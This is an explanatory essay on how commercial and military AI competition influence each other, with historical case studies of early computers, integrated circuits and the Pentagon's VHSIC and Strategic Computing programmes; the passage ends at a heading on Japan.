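# How commercial and military AI competition feed each other

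## What the two races are and how one can speed up the other

Commercial and military competition over artificial intelligence (AI) are separate races that draw on much of the same technology. In the commercial race, firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete to release and sell more capable AI before their rivals. In the military race, states such as the United States and China compete to be first to put more capable AI into their armed forces and intelligence services. The races affect each other because a firm can sell the same model to a bank and an air force, and because a government worried about a foreign army can pay or pressure a firm to move faster.

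How closely the commercial and military races are linked matters for safety. A safety constraint is any rule, contract term or practice that limits how people build or use AI in order to reduce harm. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one under which each company would set limits on how capable its models may become, and would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A month later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) by publishing his own company's measurements. Firms that make a promise of this kind mostly have to worry about each other if the two races are loosely linked, but if the link is tight, the promise could fail because a defence ministry wants the next model sooner.

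### Terms

In a spin-off, such as the jet engine, the military pays for a technology first and civilian markets take it up later. *Dual Use Technology* (Bailey, 1993), a US Air Force colonel's study, lists the jet engine with computers and semiconductors among the products that owed their commercial viability to early federal research money. In a spin-on, the technology starts in civilian markets and the military adopts it. The US Air Force's KC-10A tanker, a modified DC-10 airliner, is one of the examples in *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996).

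A dual-use technology can serve both civilian and military purposes. For example, an imaging sensor can be used in a video camera or a surveillance system. The term describes what a technology could do, not necessarily how people use it. White and colleagues note that cost, performance or regulation can keep a dual-use item out of one of its two markets.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, has published trained parameters, so anyone, including an army, can run and alter it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found misuse of such models harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Compute is the computing power developers use to train or run models. The safety report estimated that the largest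 training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### Channels between the races

Influence can pass from one race to the other in at least seven ways, and several usually operate at once.

Money is the easiest link between the two races to trace. A military contract can pay for research that a firm reuses in civilian products, and civilian sales can pay for research that armed forces later buy. Good evidence that the money sped up research would be a firm that, after receiving it, spent more on research than the contract covered or took up work it had earlier declined to fund. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, reports that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United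 States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the 2024 total. Large US cloud companies put over $300 billion into data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. The two figures measure different things, and the venture figure excludes government contracts, but the gap is so wide that venture money for defence is unlikely to determine how fast frontier models advance.

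One race can also speed up the other less directly, by lowering its costs. When one side's orders raise production, the price drops for the other side as well. The Potomac Institute, a US research organisation, lists commercial economies of scale among the things that dual-use policy is meant to exploit. In the other direction, early military orders helped lower the price of integrated circuits for commercial buyers. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, observes that training an algorithm takes a great deal of hardware, while running the finished one takes far less. An army can therefore use a model whose training costs commercial customers have largely covered. Evidence of this effect would be a price that fell as one side's orders grew, followed by purchases by the other side that the old price had ruled out.

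Sometimes a finished technology moves from one side to the other, as the DC-10 did. When this happens, the same product, or a lightly altered one, appears in service on the other side some time after its first release. The alterations can still be expensive, since military AI may need hardening against electronic warfare, spoofing and hacking that would be much less of a problem for a civilian user.

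Bailey found that little technology moves between the sectors "without substantial human involvement", so the movement of skilled people is a channel of its own. People have often left military work for civilian jobs. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, quote Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, who complained in 1896 that most of the sailors and officers who became proficient in electricity left for civilian life. Horowitz reports a similar worry about AI engineers, whose commercial salaries armed forces struggle to match. People can also move the other way. During the war with Spain in 1898, a vice-president of General Electric formed a volunteer corps of about a thousand electricians and engineers. Career records would reveal this channel, especially where a project started or stalled when particular people moved.

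Data could flow in either direction. Drone footage might train a model that a firm then sells to civilians, and corrections from civilian users might improve a model that an army later buys. A contract giving a firm rights over military data would be some evidence that such data helps commercial models. A measured gain on civilian tasks after training on that data would be much stronger evidence, but firms and armies tend to keep such results private.

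Fear of a rival can speed up a race without any transaction. A government that believes a foreign state is ahead may fund its own firms, relax the rules on them or rescue them in a downturn. Bego expects strategic concerns to pressure governments to prop up the AI market, which could let high spending continue after investors have grown sceptical. Horowitz argues that states tend to assume the worst about a rival's progress in AI because it is much harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier. Game theorists have built formal models of races like this. Speeches about a rival are weak evidence that fear changed what a firm or government did, since firms and ministries both gain from making them. A budget or release date that changed after news from abroad would be stronger evidence, particularly if internal papers gave that news as the reason.

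The last channel is changes in rules. A 1992 US law directed the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) to consider commercially available technology first, where previously it had ranked last. Rules can also set contract terms, such as an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's own limits. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and concluded that they found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contract law, which he ranks among the most significant obstacles to working with it. The best evidence for this channel is that firms covered by a new rule change their behaviour while other firms do not. The text of a law is not enough evidence, because a law may have little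 effect at first. Bailey recounts that this happened with a 1980 act directing federal laboratories to pass technology to industry, partly because many defence managers did not know the policy had changed.

### Four answers

Writers have given four broad answers to which race drives the other, and some writers accept parts of more than one.

**Commercial racing drives military capability.** Bowne takes this view of AI, arguing that industry funds and advances most of it for civilian uses and the Pentagon has to find ways to buy it. *U.S. Military Innovation In The 21st Century* likewise treats AI and biometrics as spin-on technologies, meaning civilian technologies that the military adopts, in a period when the commercial sector leads innovation. If this is right, new military capabilities should follow commercial releases after a delay for procurement.

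**Military demand drives commercial progress.** The usual reference is the economist Vernon Ruttan's 2006 book *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, part of a literature on how military investment helped incubate some widely used technologies. Silicon Valley grew out of defence contracting, and Bego thinks today's defence spending could help smaller countries' AI industries mature in the same way. However, steam engines and electricity began as commercial developments, so military money cannot be necessary. It can also pull research away from the market. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how political pressure made it hard to stop defence needs from crowding out commercial ones in the Technology Reinvestment Project, a Clinton-era programme meant to serve both.

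**Both races follow from a common cause.** If a technology is useful for nearly everything, firms and armies will each pursue it for their own reasons, and both will make progress even if neither speeds up the other. Ding and Dafoe (2023) give the fullest theory behind this explanation in *Engines of power*, the published version of their 2021 paper. They start from the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, which has great room for continual improvement, spreads into a wide range of uses, and yields its full benefit only when other technologies change around it. For example, factories gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their power systems so that each machine had its own motor. Every general-purpose technology is dual-use, meaning it serves both the commercial and military sectors, but some dual-use technologies,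 such as aircraft engines, have too few applications to be general-purpose.

Ding and Dafoe derive three expectations about military effects from this. The effects should be broad, arriving through many small applications more than through one decisive weapon. Some should be indirect, because the technology raises industrial output, which supplies wars. They should also be late, because armed forces must first retrain and reorganise. Electricity fits all three. It gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and centrally directed gunnery, not the death rays that inventors and journalists had predicted. Electric motors rose from under 5 per cent of installed horsepower in US manufacturing in 1899 to 55 per cent in 1919, and the factories they powered equipped the armies of both world wars. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899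 but took about fifteen years to absorb it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that the civilian economy sets the direction of such a technology because it has far more uses for it, so armies with a strong civilian industry behind them gain most. They compare Britain with Russia. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army was short of signalling equipment and of people trained to use it. It revealed its marching orders over the radio and lost 100,000 men as prisoners. General backwardness could explain that, so they also compare the two countries on submarines, a narrow technology from the same years, and find Russia much closer to Britain. The control is clever, but it covers only one technology and two countries. Looking over a longer period, CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that Europe's share of world manufacturing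 rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. Those figures fit the indirect route from industry to arms, but they don't isolate it from other causes of empire.

**The link is weak, because armed forces absorb technology slowly.** The main argument comes from Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who says that adoption matters more than invention. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and used it to carry spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, less attached to the battleship, turned it into a mobile airfield. In the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them. Horowitz explains such differences by what he calls adoption capacity,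 which depends on how much money an innovation requires and how much it disrupts an organisation's main task and the standing of its leading people. The US military declined to fund production of the X-47B, an uncrewed aircraft that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, and which threatened pilots' careers in a way that software for sorting drone video does not.

Neither Horowitz nor Ding and Dafoe hold this fourth view in its pure form. Horowitz thinks that commercially driven AI could spread quickly to many armies and narrow the gaps between them, while AI that only armies develop would favour whoever gets there first. Ding and Dafoe, using the example of electricity, reply that armies are slow to adopt a technology even after they can buy it, and that this can reinforce existing leads. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's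 later book, describes a similar argument about whole economies, that wide adoption matters more than pioneering a few leading industries.

Much depends on how long adoption takes. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its long gestation could last until around the 2050s. In their 2021 version, they acknowledge that adoption in general may be speeding up. AI may also spread faster because a firm can deliver a model over a network without rewiring a ship, even if training and doctrine still change at the old pace. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems built for one task such as recognising images, and he left open whether the most important military uses would have civilian counterparts. General-purpose models have made such counterparts more likely, since one model can write code for a retailer and summarise reports for an intelligence officer, but software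 that runs a battle at machine speed may still have none.

### Testing the direction

Three questions help decide between these answers in a given case: who paid first, who moved first, and what would probably have happened without the other side. If one side paid for the early work and the other adopted it later, the first probably influenced the second. If each side funded its own work and both moved at about the same time, a common cause is the better explanation. A long gap between a product's release on one side and its use on the other suggests that the link between them is weak.

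Electricity shows that dates alone can mislead about whether the military or industry led in a technology. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, decades before most factories had electric motors. But by the 1890s, Fiske reckoned, Americans had invested many times more in electrical companies and university departments than in all the navy's ships. Judged by spending, the military did lead in radar. The US government's wartime research office spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and radar countermeasures, more than on anything else.

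The hardest of the three questions is what would have happened otherwise, and the best evidence usually comes from a place where one side was missing or weak. In Russia before 1914, the military trained scientists, subsidised domestic industry, tested equipment and bought more electricity than any other customer, yet the country still had no leading electrical company when the war cut off imports. Military demand could not create an electrical industry there. The Russian case doesn't show whether British or American industry would have electrified as fast without naval orders.

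## Early computers and integrated circuits, 1950 to 1978

In the United States after 1950, unlike in Russia before 1914, military demand helped create two new industries, electronic computers and integrated circuits. Integrated circuits, or chips, combine transistors and other components in a single piece of semiconductor material such as silicon. Federal agencies, many of them military, were the first large customers for computers and then for chips, but commercial buyers later overtook the government in both markets. Enough figures on contracts, sales and prices survive to separate what the military paid for from what firms did on their own.

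### IBM, the 701 and SAGE

In the late 1940s, IBM's managers saw no commercial market for computers and considered profitable electric accounting machines the company's natural business. Flamm's chapter *Military Roots* (1988) describes how the Korean War changed their plans. Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, pledged the company's resources to the war effort in 1950. IBM staff surveyed the government's computing needs, and Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., persuaded him that federal demand would support a run of twenty machines. IBM called the new computer the Defense Calculator and later renamed it the 701.

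The military contributed to the development of the IBM 701 by providing a market for it. IBM paid for the development itself because it expected healthy government sales, and its engineers finished in under eighteen months. The company had built nineteen by 1954 and rented each for $20,000 a month, when its other machines rented for about $300. The first 701 to leave IBM's premises went to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in March 1953, according to *Military Procurement and Technology Development* (Ruttan, 2005).

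IBM engineers had started an experimental computer, the Tape Processing Machine, at the end of 1949, before work began on the 701. IBM pulled people off that project to build the Defense Calculator, as the 701 was first called, and reused parts of the tape machine's technology in it. The tape machine later became the 702, IBM's first business computer, which reached customers in 1954. An improved 701, the 704, entered the commercial market the same year. The war may have delayed IBM's business computer even as it got the company into computing. Commercial rivalry was also pushing IBM into computing, since the UNIVAC was already attracting business interest when the first 701s came out. But the UNIVAC had federal backing too, from the Army (through the Census Bureau) and the Air Force.

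A modest government order could help tip a commercial decision, as it did with the IBM 650, a smaller business machine announced in 1953. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) reports that IBM forecast sales of 250 machines, 50 of them to the federal government, and that this forecast influenced its decision to go ahead. IBM eventually sold 1,800. It had badly underestimated commercial demand, and the federal orders reduced the risk of a project that would have paid off without them.

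The military paid directly for the development of the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air-defence network of the 1950s. The Air Force wanted computers that could take in radar data, pick out hostile aircraft and choose interceptors in real time. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already built a fast computer called Whirlwind with Navy and Air Force money. The Whirlwind team moved into MIT's new Lincoln Laboratory, which worked with IBM on the SAGE computers. IBM built 54 of them.

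Core memory was probably the most valuable product of this work. Some early computers stored data as sound pulses travelling through mercury, which was slow and prone to breakdown, and others used unreliable cathode ray tubes. Jay Forrester's group at MIT instead stored each binary digit in the magnetisation of a small ring. MIT and IBM produced these memories jointly for SAGE, and core memory was the usual form of main memory in computers from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. IBM put large core memories in its System/360, the family of computers that became the industry standard. Researchers at Harvard and the electronics company RCA were exploring similar ideas in 1949, so somebody would probably have developed core memory without SAGE. The Air Force paid to make it reliable and to produce it in quantity, and IBM learned how to do both.

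Flamm estimates that federal funds covered 59 per cent of the computer research spending of seven large firms, including IBM, between 1949 and 1959. By 1966 federal installations made up no more than a tenth of the computers in the United States. Rivals such as Sperry Rand also built advanced machines for defence agencies, so military money does not explain why IBM in particular came to dominate the commercial market. Mowery points to the marketing and manufacturing skills IBM had developed over its long history in office equipment.

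The US armed forces also wanted technical information about computers to reach industry and universities, because they expected to need a large civilian base to draw on. The British and Soviet militaries were more secretive. The US Army and Navy partly paid for a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The plans for it circulated widely, and IBM modelled the 701's logical structure on that machine.

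### Why missiles needed chips

Military electronics in the 1950s was often unreliable. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on government and microelectronics, cites a 1952 study that found 60 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of its vacuum tubes. Transistors were more reliable, but designers kept adding parts. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, Air Force Systems Command's own account from about 1965, reports that the B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War. Each connection between parts was another place where a system could fail, and integrated circuits eliminated many of these connections.

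The Air Force also needed to save weight. In 1962 it wanted its Minuteman nuclear missile to fly further without losing payload or reliability. Developing a new propulsion system would have been expensive, and the alternative was to shrink the electronics. Autonetics, a division of North American Aviation working on the improved missile, compared three ways to do this and then proposed integrated circuits, which the Air Force adopted for the Minuteman II. In the same year the US space agency, NASA, announced that it would use integrated circuits in the prototype guidance computer for Apollo, its programme to land people on the Moon.

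Few commercial customers had a comparable reason to pay for integrated circuits. The first ones were relatively slow, replaced only a handful of components and cost many times as much as the separate parts, according to the Computer History Museum's chip-history entry *1962*. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker in 1960, decided against using them in the System/360, according to Slomovic. Ruttan writes that the System/360 did use them, but Slomovic's account fits better with History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, which dates IBM's first computer with integrated circuits to 1969. Scientific Data Systems, a small new company, had shipped such a computer in 1964.

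### Who bought the chips

The best-known figures on the early chip market come from the economist John Tilton's 1971 study of the semiconductor industry, and Slomovic reproduces them. The column for other buyers is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Year | Total US shipments ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Government share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
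| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37 |

Government purchases rose every year, and in 1968 they were almost thirty times their 1962 level. The government's share fell only because other buyers' spending grew faster, passing government spending in 1967. The military's share of a market can therefore fall even while the military is buying more.

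Tilton estimated the government figures for the first three years. His "government" also includes NASA and the Federal Aviation Agency, so part of this demand was civilian. Another series, which Mowery prints, gives the same $79 million market for 1965 but puts the government's share at 55 per cent instead of 72. Both series show the share falling steeply, though at different rates. Mowery's continues to 1978, when the government bought 10 per cent of a $2.08 billion market. That was about $208 million, down from about $241 million in 1974, so the government's spending on chips had fallen as well as its share. Military demand fell below a tenth of the market by the 1990s.

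Historians' accounts conflict, but Apollo probably bought more integrated circuits than Minuteman II at first, and Minuteman II passed it by 1965. The Computer History Museum calls Apollo's guidance computer the largest user of integrated circuits "through 1965", but also says that Minuteman II had overtaken it by 1965. Another of the museum's pages repeats the claim about Minuteman II, and the spending figures support it. Apollo used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, a total of $4 million to $6 million, while the government had spent about $54 million on chips by the end of 1964. An order of Apollo's size could have made it the largest buyer in 1962 or 1963, when the market was tiny, but is unlikely to have kept it ahead for much longer. Apollo's buying was also uneven. *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (Hall, 1965), an MIT report on the guidance computer, records that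 nobody bought the computer's standard chip between June and October 1964, so the production line shut down for a time.

The two programmes bought different kinds of chip. Apollo's engineers built all the computer's logic from one simple circuit, a three-input NOR gate, which gives an "on" signal only when all three of its inputs are off. Each computer needed about 4,000 of these chips. Hall explains that using a single design let MIT order large numbers from several suppliers and quickly establish how reliable the part was. These orders gave manufacturers practice in making a standard part in volume. The Minuteman II needed custom circuits, so the programme paid manufacturers to learn how to design new ones. Texas Instruments won a contract in the autumn of 1962 to design some of them (the museum's pages say 13 in one place and 22 in another), and Westinghouse and Clevite developed others.

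### What volume did to price

Large orders made later chips cheaper. Mowery cites Tilton's finding that production costs for early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time the total number made so far doubled. Economists call this relationship a learning curve.

If the cost of a chip falls by 25 per cent each time the total number made doubles, a chip that starts at $50 costs $37.50 after one doubling and about $28 after two. After ten doublings, when the industry has made about a thousand times as many chips as at the start, it costs $50 × 0.75¹⁰, or about $2.80. The result depends heavily on the rate. After the same ten doublings, the chip would cost about $5.40 at 20 per cent and about $1.40 at 30 per cent.

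Early orders matter so much because a manufacturer's first doublings of cumulative output take few chips. A manufacturer that has made 1,000 chips needs to sell only another 1,000 to double its output, but once it has made a million, it needs to sell another million. A government willing to pay $50 each for the first few thousand could therefore greatly reduce the cost for later customers who would never have paid that much.

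Prices fell at about the rate Tilton's finding would predict. Air Force Systems Command put 1964 shipments at roughly two million chips, which with Tilton's sales figure of $41 million gives an average price of about $20. The Air Force expected shipments of eight million in 1965, and that year's sales of $79 million would imply a price of about $10. Cumulative output would have roughly quadrupled over the year, and a 25 per cent fall with each of the two doublings would take the price from $20 to a little over $11. The match is only approximate, because the 1965 quantity was a forecast and prices can fall for reasons other than costs.

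A learning curve alone does not prove that military orders caused the fall in costs. Lower costs also lead customers to buy more, so output and cost would move together even if the savings came from research. Fairchild Semiconductor's planar process, a way of making transistors that also suited integrated circuits, dates from 1958, before there were any chip orders. The Apollo programme offers more direct evidence that manufacturers learned from production. Its engineers put each batch of chips through heat, spinning and electrical tests and analysed the failures. Up to October 1964, 1.8 per cent of one supplier's chips failed this screening, and 5 per cent of another's. After the production line for Apollo's standard chip restarted in late 1964, the quality of several batches became unstable. Customers quickly sent the manufacturer their test results, and fewer chips in later batches failed.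 Commercial customers later benefited from whatever the suppliers learned.

A few products moved almost directly from government to commercial use. The first commercial product to use an integrated circuit was a Zenith hearing aid, whose chip was adapted from one for a NASA satellite. Slomovic thinks such direct transfers were unusual. More often, suppliers drew on their experience of military production to make different chips for commercial customers.

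### Who did the inventing

The armed forces knew by the early 1950s that they needed smaller and more reliable electronics, but their own research programmes did not produce the integrated circuit. The Navy spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Project Tinkertoy, which automated the assembly of circuits from separate parts and was obsolete by the time it ended. The Army spent $26 million on stackable "micro-modules", mostly at RCA. The Air Force backed "molecular electronics", which aimed to make a block of material work as a whole circuit without recognisable parts, and gave Westinghouse a contract for it in 1959.

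In August and September 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated circuits whose parts were all made of semiconductor material. He worked without government funding, but he and his employer knew of the military's interest. The Air Force then gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop the idea. At Fairchild, Robert Noyce saw that the planar process would let factories mass-produce such circuits, and he filed for a patent in 1959. According to the Air Force's own history, Fairchild developed its first chips without government support.

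Mowery compares the prospect of military contracts to a prize. Anybody can try for a prize, and it pays only for success, whereas a research grant pays whether or not the work succeeds, so the government has to choose promising people in advance. Texas Instruments spent its own money on Kilby's work because it expected the military to buy a chip that met its needs. This helps explain how the armed forces could choose the wrong technical approaches and still get the chips they wanted.

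According to Tilton, new semiconductor firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild made 63 per cent of the industry's sales in 1959 but received only 22 per cent of federal research contracts. Most of the research money went to established electronics companies. The figures describe the transistor industry just before chips came on the market, and sales are an imperfect measure of invention, but they suggest that the government was poor at predicting which firms would succeed. It was better at buying from them afterwards, as the military often awarded large procurement contracts to firms with little or no record of supplying it. Western European defence ministries tended to favour established suppliers.

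The military's purchasing rules also spread knowledge between competitors. To avoid depending on one manufacturer, the military required a "second source", another US firm that could make an identical part. Firms had to exchange designs and enough manufacturing knowledge to meet this requirement. The arrangement could also help a small company, because customers were more willing to adopt its new chip if a larger firm could make it too.

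Research contracts could still matter by encouraging companies to spend their own money. Noyce wrote in 1964 that an initial government outlay of $2 million had grown into about $100 million of research spending, and that company-sponsored work stimulated by military support had produced much more of the new technology than direct subsidy. But he gave no breakdown of the $100 million, and he was selling chips to the military at the time. Some of that spending might have happened anyway, and firms may have been responding more to expected orders than to research funding.

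In *An Existential Entrepreneur*, Brock gives the military a larger role, describing it as an entrepreneur that funded research and new manufacturing methods and then created a market by buying the results with little regard to price. A 1977 MIT study, which Slomovic quotes, concluded that defence-sponsored projects had directly produced "substantially none" of the major semiconductor innovations. The two views are compatible if Brock is describing how the industry was built and the MIT study is describing where its inventions came from. The transistor fits this pattern. Bell Laboratories invented it in 1947 while looking for better telephone equipment, and told the armed forces only a week before the public because it feared they would classify it. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor research.

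### Without the missiles

Estimates of how much military support sped up development differ, partly because they concern different technologies. Ruttan, citing Flamm and the historian Paul Edwards, says that military support advanced modern computers by at least a decade. For chips, Slomovic sets out the sceptical case that government involvement brought the industry forward by a few years at best. On this view, the telephone system would have created demand for transistors in its exchanges, and computers would eventually have become so large that they needed integrated circuits to keep failures down.

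The longer estimate is more plausible for computers than for chips. In the late 1940s military officials tried and failed to persuade established companies and investment bankers that computers were a business opportunity. The Defense Department then paid for development itself. Mowery counts at least nineteen government-funded projects that produced computers between 1945 and 1955, and no private source offered money on that scale. But "at least a decade" is a historian's judgement, not a measurement, and IBM's experience with the 650 suggests that business demand was stronger than the companies realised.

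Tilton's figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer chip costs would have taken to fall without government orders. The industry had shipped $61 million worth of chips by the end of 1964, of which buyers outside the government had taken only $7 million. Those buyers' cumulative purchases did not reach $61 million until about the middle of 1966. If costs depended only on cumulative output, and those buyers had spent the same amounts without government orders, chips would have reached their late-1964 cost about eighteen months later. The delay would have been somewhat shorter because prices were falling, so a dollar bought more chips in 1966 than in 1964. However, government orders had already helped to lower the prices that commercial customers paid. At 1962 prices they would have bought far fewer chips, and the delay could easily have stretched to several years. Noyce underestimated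 commercial demand. He thought in 1964 that military and space uses might still take as much as 55 per cent of chips in 1970, but the government's share was already down to 37 per cent in 1968.

Britain offers a partial comparison, because it had the idea for the integrated circuit early but bought on a smaller scale. In 1952 Geoffrey Dummer of the Royal Radar Establishment proposed that a solid block with no connecting wires could hold a complete electronic circuit. In 1961 the British firm Ferranti developed one of Europe's first families of logic chips, for the Royal Navy. But the economist Franco Malerba, quoted by Mowery, points out that Britain was gradually withdrawing from missile and space programmes just as the United States was expanding its own. Malerba adds that European governments put more of their money into research at state and university laboratories, most of it unconnected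 to commercial products, while American contracts concentrated on development. The comparison suggests that government spending helped American firms, but they had other advantages too. After settling an antitrust case in 1956, AT&T, the owner of Bell Laboratories, licensed its transistor patents to any firm that wanted them at nominal rates.

By the 1970s, commercial demand could support a major invention without military help. The microprocessor, which Intel introduced in 1971, put a computer's central processor on a single chip. Its first customers were makers of electronic calculators.

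## Strategic Computing and the shift to commercial technology, 1980 to 1994

By the late 1970s the US government was a minor customer for chips, and manufacturers served their commercial buyers first. In *Cold War Armory*, a history of military contracting in Silicon Valley, Heinrich (2002) gives the example of Intel's 8086 microprocessor, which Intel released to commercial customers in June 1978. The military version followed two years later, when civilians could already buy the next model. Part of the delay came from military rules that required chips for the armed forces to be made in American plants under a strict Army-Navy quality system. The Pentagon spent much of the 1980s trying to regain its lead with its own research programmes, and by 1994 it was rewriting its rules so that it could buy commercial products.

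### The military's own chips

The Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme (VHSIC) ran from March 1980 to September 1990 and cost about $918 million. According to its final report, the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), by 1980 many weapons were getting new chip technology ten years or more after its commercial release, and the lag was growing. Weapon designers could not just buy commercial chips, because most could not withstand the radiation and extreme temperatures that military equipment had to survive. The Pentagon therefore wanted chips that met military standards and were at least as advanced as anything on the commercial market.

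The programme called for two generations of chips. The first was to have features 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide and run at 25 megahertz, and the second was to have 0.5-micron features and run at 100 megahertz. Smaller features let designers fit more transistors on a chip. Slomovic reports that the Pentagon told bidders it preferred suppliers of military systems to chip makers, because it expected those suppliers to put the chips into weapons sooner. The programme's costs grew from an initial figure of about $200 million. In 1985 GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, advised the Defense Secretary not to approve another $62.2 million in subsidies for installing the chips in weapons. Congress raised the programme's funding instead.

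The first fully working chip appeared in February 1983, and the programme office maintains that both generations reached the prototype stage before equivalent commercial chips reached production. The chips were then slow to enter military systems, because a new weapon took about ten years to develop and managers hesitated to risk an expensive, untried part. In 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving circuit boards with VHSIC chips, according to Slomovic. A radar processor for the F-16 fighter was due to enter production in 1991, eight years after the first working chip.

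Commercial firms moved faster. Intel had refused to join VHSIC, and in 1989 it released the 80486, a processor with more than a million transistors and 1-micron features. That December the contractor TRW demonstrated a VHSIC "superchip" with finer features and over four million transistors, more than half of them spares. But according to the programme's chronology, it ran at 12 megahertz, far below the target of 100. Secrecy also held the programme back. The Pentagon restricted commercial use of VHSIC technology to keep it from the Soviet Union, and contractors worried that Japanese firms would take the much larger civilian market.

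Leonard Weisberg, who helped start VHSIC and later became a vice-president at Honeywell, one of its main contractors, estimated that the programme brought advanced military chips forward by three to five years. He wrote that Honeywell alone had invested about $300 million of its own money. Slomovic gives about the same figure for all the contractors together, so it is uncertain how much private spending the programme attracted. Its clearest civilian benefit was VHDL, a language for describing a chip's structure and behaviour. Engineers can use a VHDL description to simulate a chip before making it, or to pass the design to a second manufacturer. The language became an industry standard in 1987 and is still in use.

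VHSIC took up almost all of the Pentagon's money for silicon research in the 1980s, according to the Advisory Group on Electron Devices, a federal advisory committee. That support ended with the programme, except for a few narrow projects at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

### Strategic Computing

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 through its Strategic Computing programme, which aimed to produce machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The fullest history is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its support, and the historians never had complete access to the agency's files. They filled the gaps with interviews and papers from former employees' garages and attics.

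Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, first proposed the programme to industry, where it met little enthusiasm. Companies generally preferred research that would lead to products within three to five years, which suggests that commercial competition alone would not have led them to fund the programme at that time. Cooper and Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, then disagreed about how to present it to Congress. Kahn wanted to fund better chips, computer designs and AI software and let uses emerge from them, because he thought nobody could predict what the research would find. Cooper believed that Congress would pay only for specific military products. While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer new to the agency, rewrite the plan around three such products. The plan called for $50 million in the first year, rising to $150 million a year.

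The autonomous land vehicle, intended for the Army, was supposed to drive 50 kilometres across open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. It would need an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The planners estimated that this system would have to apply about 7,000 rules a second, while existing ones managed 50 to 100. The vision system would need computers at least 250 times faster than those of the day. By 1985, the aerospace company Martin Marietta had a vehicle following a road near Denver. In an off-road test in 1987, it covered about 600 metres at roughly 3 kilometres an hour. DARPA soon wound the project down, though researchers at Carnegie Mellon University continued to work on self-driving vehicles.

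The pilot's associate was meant to help Air Force fighter pilots with tasks from navigation to tactics, and to understand speech in a noisy cockpit. It had to work in real time because a pilot closing on an enemy faster than sound could not wait minutes for advice. Monitoring the aircraft's power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could require processing about a hundred times faster than computers then achieved. Contractors demonstrated versions in flight simulators, but none entered service in a fighter.

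The Navy's battle-management system was meant to work out the positions of enemy and friendly forces from uncertain reports, propose strikes, simulate the results and write an operations plan. The planners expected it to need 20,000 rules, ten times as many as existing expert systems had. The Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii received working software, including a program called FRESH that helped staff choose a replacement when a ship became unfit for duty. This was much less than planned, but it was the closest any of the three projects came to everyday military use.

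Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it promised, despite some remarkable technical successes. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of their book, infers that many of the program's goals were premature. In December 1984 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, endorsed the program's three applications, but Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett dissented. Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360, and Everett had worked on Whirlwind and SAGE. Both doubted that AI was as ready as the plan assumed. Brooks suggested concentrating on powerful microcomputers, which commercial demand was already improving. Computing did develop in that direction, but Strategic Computing neither anticipated nor led the change.

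### Japan and the AI boom

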